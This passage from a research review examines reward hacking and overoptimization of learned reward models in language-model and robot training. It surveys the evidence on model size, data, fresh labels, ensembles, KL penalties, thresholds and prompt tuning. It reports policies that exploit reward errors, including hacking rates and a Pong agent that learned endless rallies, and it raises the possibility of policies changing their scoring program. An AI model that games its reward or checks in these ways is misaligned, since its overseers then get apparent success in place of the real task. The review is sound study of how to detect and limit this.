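A larger reward model raises and delays the peak in the true score, but the score still declines afterwards as long as $\beta$ is above zero. The coefficients followed roughly logarithmic trends, so each further improvement of the same amount requires multiplying the model's size again. The substitute judge had the same architecture as the smaller reward models, so the experiment can't show how much more closely a larger model matches real people's judgments.

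Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, much as Inverse Preference Learning does for robots. The paper uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward.

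Larger visual reward models have not consistently done better in recent tests. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest CLIP model, but GPT-5 mini made smaller errors than GPT-5 on RoboRewardBench. Gumbsch and colleagues trained policies for two simulated tasks on yes-or-no rewards from Qwen3-VL. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter version with the 32-billion one did not substantially improve the policies and sometimes made them worse. A larger model probably helps most when a smaller one can't tell success from failure at all.

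Wang and colleagues also argue that hacking gets worse as the policy becomes more capable, but two experiments that varied the policy's size don't show this. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same KL divergence, and that the gap between learned and true scores was nearly the same for both. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, larger policies hacked the simplest reward less often, though nearly all of the improvement came by 8 billion parameters. The hacking rate on clear questions was 19.1% at that size and 18.3% at 32 billion.

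The largest policy improved further when the reward also compared answers with a reference. Its hacking rate was then 11.9%, though 26.4% of its answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. These policies could only write answers, so neither experiment allowed exploits such as changing the scoring program, which more capable policies may find.

### More data and different data

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. More data helped after that, but they found no simple formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

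$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

This follows from a simple model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed reward. The highest of many rewards grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number, and $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers. A larger $K$ therefore stops helping once it passes about $\log M$, and beyond that the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

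If the formula holds, extra comparisons soon add little to the achievable gain. Ignoring constants, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises it by a factor of $\sqrt{11.5/9.2}\approx1.12$. Doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would require $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, comparisons.

This law applies to more data of the same kind, because all the answers came from one fixed policy, whereas Lee and colleagues are asking for different data. Recordings of failed attempts improved Robometer, and *VLAW* reports a similar effect in a world model. A world model is a network that predicts a video of what a robot's actions will cause. After training on expert demonstrations, it predicted success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed to handle an object properly. With the robot's own attempts, including failures, added to the training data, it did so in only 1 of 20. It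 also recognized slightly fewer real successes, 26 of 30 instead of 28. A world model is not a reward model, but both can become too optimistic when their training data contains few failures.

Broad training data still has to resemble the setting where the reward will be used. Gumbsch and colleagues tested RoboReward, a competitor to their own method, on simulated Meta-World tasks. It did not produce useful policies, even when they changed how they scaled its scores to check whether their rescaling was the problem. They suspect that training on real-robot recordings transferred poorly to the simulator. Broad data also doesn't establish which feature decided a person's choice. In the cube experiment, stated reasons helped to identify that feature.

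### Labeling the current policy's behavior

A policy trained to get high scores can also fail in ways that nobody thought to include in the data. Christiano and colleagues address this by asking people to judge the policy's latest behavior during training.

The bound on average error shows why this works. It depends on $C$, the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the training data. If half of the data comes from the current policy, no pair can be more than twice as common in the policy's behavior as in the data, so $C$ is at most 2. If only a tenth does, $C$ is at most 10, compared with 100 in the earlier example. The reward model still has to fit the new data well, and the labeling has to continue because the policy changes again as it trains on the corrected reward.

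Without this step, a Pong agent in 2017 learned to play endless rallies, because its reward model was trained only on early comparisons. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the early clips probably taught the reward model that returning the ball is good but showed few won points. If people had judged the later games, they could have preferred a won point to another endless rally.

Fresh labels correct only the errors judges notice. A person who mistakes a hand in front of an object for a grasp will make the same mistake with new clips from the same camera. Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and policies can adapt to each other in a way that makes their shared blind spots persist.

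Another objection is that researchers usually judge a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead use the finished reward to train a new policy from scratch, and show that this can fail. How badly it fails depends on the reward model's design and on the recordings used to train that model. One possible reason for the failure is that each version of the reward only had to improve the current policy. The final version may therefore give poor guidance to a new policy, which makes mistakes the first policy had long stopped making.

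Fresh feedback can therefore produce a good policy without producing a reward that captures what people want. That may be enough for an owner who needs one working robot, but a manufacturer who wants to train next year's robot on the same reward should first test that reward on a new policy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct flawed proxy rewards, then trains new policies on the repaired rewards. In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, these policies came close to the best possible results. In the blood-sugar task, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper advises using the same number of steps, which suggests that a repair may only hold for about as much optimization as it was tested against.

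### Ensembles and penalties

Developers who can't collect new labels during training can make the policy more cautious by training several reward models on the same comparisons and using their average or lowest score. If three models give a spinning robot arm scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, using the lowest score leaves little incentive to spin.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested such ensembles on language models in *Helping or Herding?* Combining reward models helped because models that performed similarly on familiar data could give very different scores once a policy had moved away from that data. Ensembles generalized better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in later training, but pretraining several large models takes a lot of compute. Some reward hacking remained even with separate pretraining, because all the members made similar errors.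 The same problem could arise with the feeding robot, since its recordings hardly distinguished moving toward the mouth from moving past it and every model in an ensemble might learn the wrong rule.

Another common restraint is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually measured by KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the policy's true score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. Early stopping is still useful, but it requires knowing when to stop.

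Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the initial policy's outputs score above $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, and the extreme scores are all mistakes. A new policy behaves as before, except that it draws one output in a thousand from the extreme ones:

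| Extreme outputs score above | Gain in average learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | about 2,000 | 0.020 |

When the learned reward's errors have heavy tails, the learned reward can grow without limit while the model's divergence from the original stays tiny, so no fixed penalty on divergence prevents this. The true reward barely changes, because nearly all outputs are the same as before. When the errors are normally distributed, large errors are so rare that the penalty for seeking them out grows faster than the reward, and the penalty works. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the language reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, so the heavy-tailed case is a possible failure rather than a description of current systems.

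A Preference Transformer without an output limit could fail in this way, but a CLIP reward cannot because it is bounded. A bounded reward can still be higher for the wrong behavior, as Robometer's success probability was in the drawer test.

### Thresholds, reward correction and prompt tuning

Some remedies change how developers use a visual reward model without changing the model itself. Huang and colleagues replace a continuous similarity reward with a single reward per instruction, given when the similarity passes a high threshold. They set the threshold using recordings of successful behavior. It could be the score that 90% of those recordings exceed. This controls how many successes the reward misses, but developers can't tell from successful recordings alone how many failures will pass.

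Huang and colleagues then reduce the payment for instructions that seem to be fulfilled suspiciously often. For an instruction $l$ and a recording $\tau$, the reward is

$$r(\tau,l)=\max\big(\mathbf{1}\{p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\}-p(l),\;0\big),$$

where $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity score, $\hat q$ is the threshold, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The correction $p(l)$ is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the score reached the threshold. If the model detected "climbing the ladder" at 40% of steps, the next detection earns only 0.6.

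The researchers report an average improvement of 67% for a reward based on single frames and 22% for one that uses earlier frames. The results for the single-frame reward differ greatly between games:

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Corrected similarity | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Corrected similarity and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
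| Exploration bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Most of the average gain comes from Minigrid, a game of navigation and simple objects. There, the corrected reward and the exploration bonus together did little better than the bonus alone. The combination clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Crafter, a survival game, the agent did much better without any similarity reward. The correction may be part of the reason, because it can't distinguish an instruction that the model detects too easily from one that the agent actually carries out often.

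A threshold can also make a text-generating model stricter, as in *VLAW*. With plain yes-or-no answers, its reward model had accepted 8 of 18 failures and missed 7 of 22 successes. A stricter threshold cannot recover the missed successes, and it helps little when failures score almost as high as successes, as they did when the robot opened the wrong drawer.

Gumbsch and colleagues change the wording of the question instead. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few expert demonstrations, three per task in simulation, and cuts each one off at every possible point to create examples of unfinished work. One vision-language model judges these clips. A second receives some of the mistakes and writes a new instruction, which the method keeps if it improves the objective

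$$\text{TNR}+0.01\,\text{TPR}.$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, and TPR is the share of successes that it accepts. The small weight on TPR prioritizes avoiding false positives.

On a task where a robot puts a can into a container, false positives on the demonstration clips fell from 26.1% to zero, but so did the share of successes recognized, from 100% to 68.8%. The objective rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the model reject everything would score 1.000, so the researchers ran ten searches per task to avoid selecting one. On a nut-assembly task, the chosen instruction recognized only 6.7% of successful clips, down from 33.3%.

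Policies still learned better from these stricter rewards. In Meta-World, Demo2Reward increased success rates by up to 40% over the original instructions. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate was 20% higher after about 100 episodes and matched the rate achieved by training with a hand-written success test. The method requires no model training, and judging each attempt during policy training takes the same amount of computation as before.

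Some of the tuned instructions describe incidental details of the demonstrations. Under one instruction for closing a box, an attempt counts only if the box is also visibly lifted off the table. Policies trained with such alternative wordings did about as well as the others, but Gumbsch and colleagues warn that tuned instructions could stop working if the visual conditions change. The unfinished clips also come only from expert demonstrations that go on to succeed. None shows a robot completing the task with the wrong object, so tuning on them may not prevent that failure.

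### Remedies for fixed and trainable rewards

The choice of remedy depends on whether developers can retrain the reward model and whether anyone is available to give feedback during policy training. Several entries in the table are inferred from how the methods work, because researchers have not tested every remedy on both kinds of reward.

| Remedy | Fixed CLIP scorer | Trainable preference model | Person needed during policy training? |
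|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Yes, by replacing the scorer | Yes, by training a new one | No |
| Data with more kinds of failure | Only if developers fine-tune CLIP | Yes | No, if people label it beforehand |
| Labels on the current policy's behavior | No | Yes | Yes, unless another model supplies the labels |
| Ensemble | Yes, by combining several CLIP models | Yes | No |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | Yes | Yes, but safer with limited scores | No |
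| Threshold and frequency correction | Yes, with successful recordings | Possible if scores have a stable scale | No |
| Tuned instruction | Possible, but tested on models that generate text | Only if the model takes text | No, but someone must provide demonstrations |

An ensemble of CLIP models would be easy to try because many versions are publicly available, but they all learned from web captions, so they may make the same errors with word order and position. Developers could also tune a CLIP prompt on demonstrations. Checklists like those from Demo2Reward would suit CLIP poorly, though, because it compares a whole sentence with an image and can't check each condition separately.

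Of the remedies in the table, only labels on the current policy's behavior add human information about what the policy has just learned to do. Labeling need not take much extra work on a real robot, because someone often has to reset the scene after each attempt anyway. In *VLAW*, people marked each attempt as a success or failure when they reset the robot, with 50 attempts per task type in each of two rounds. *VLAW* also used the first round's labels to retrain the reward model.
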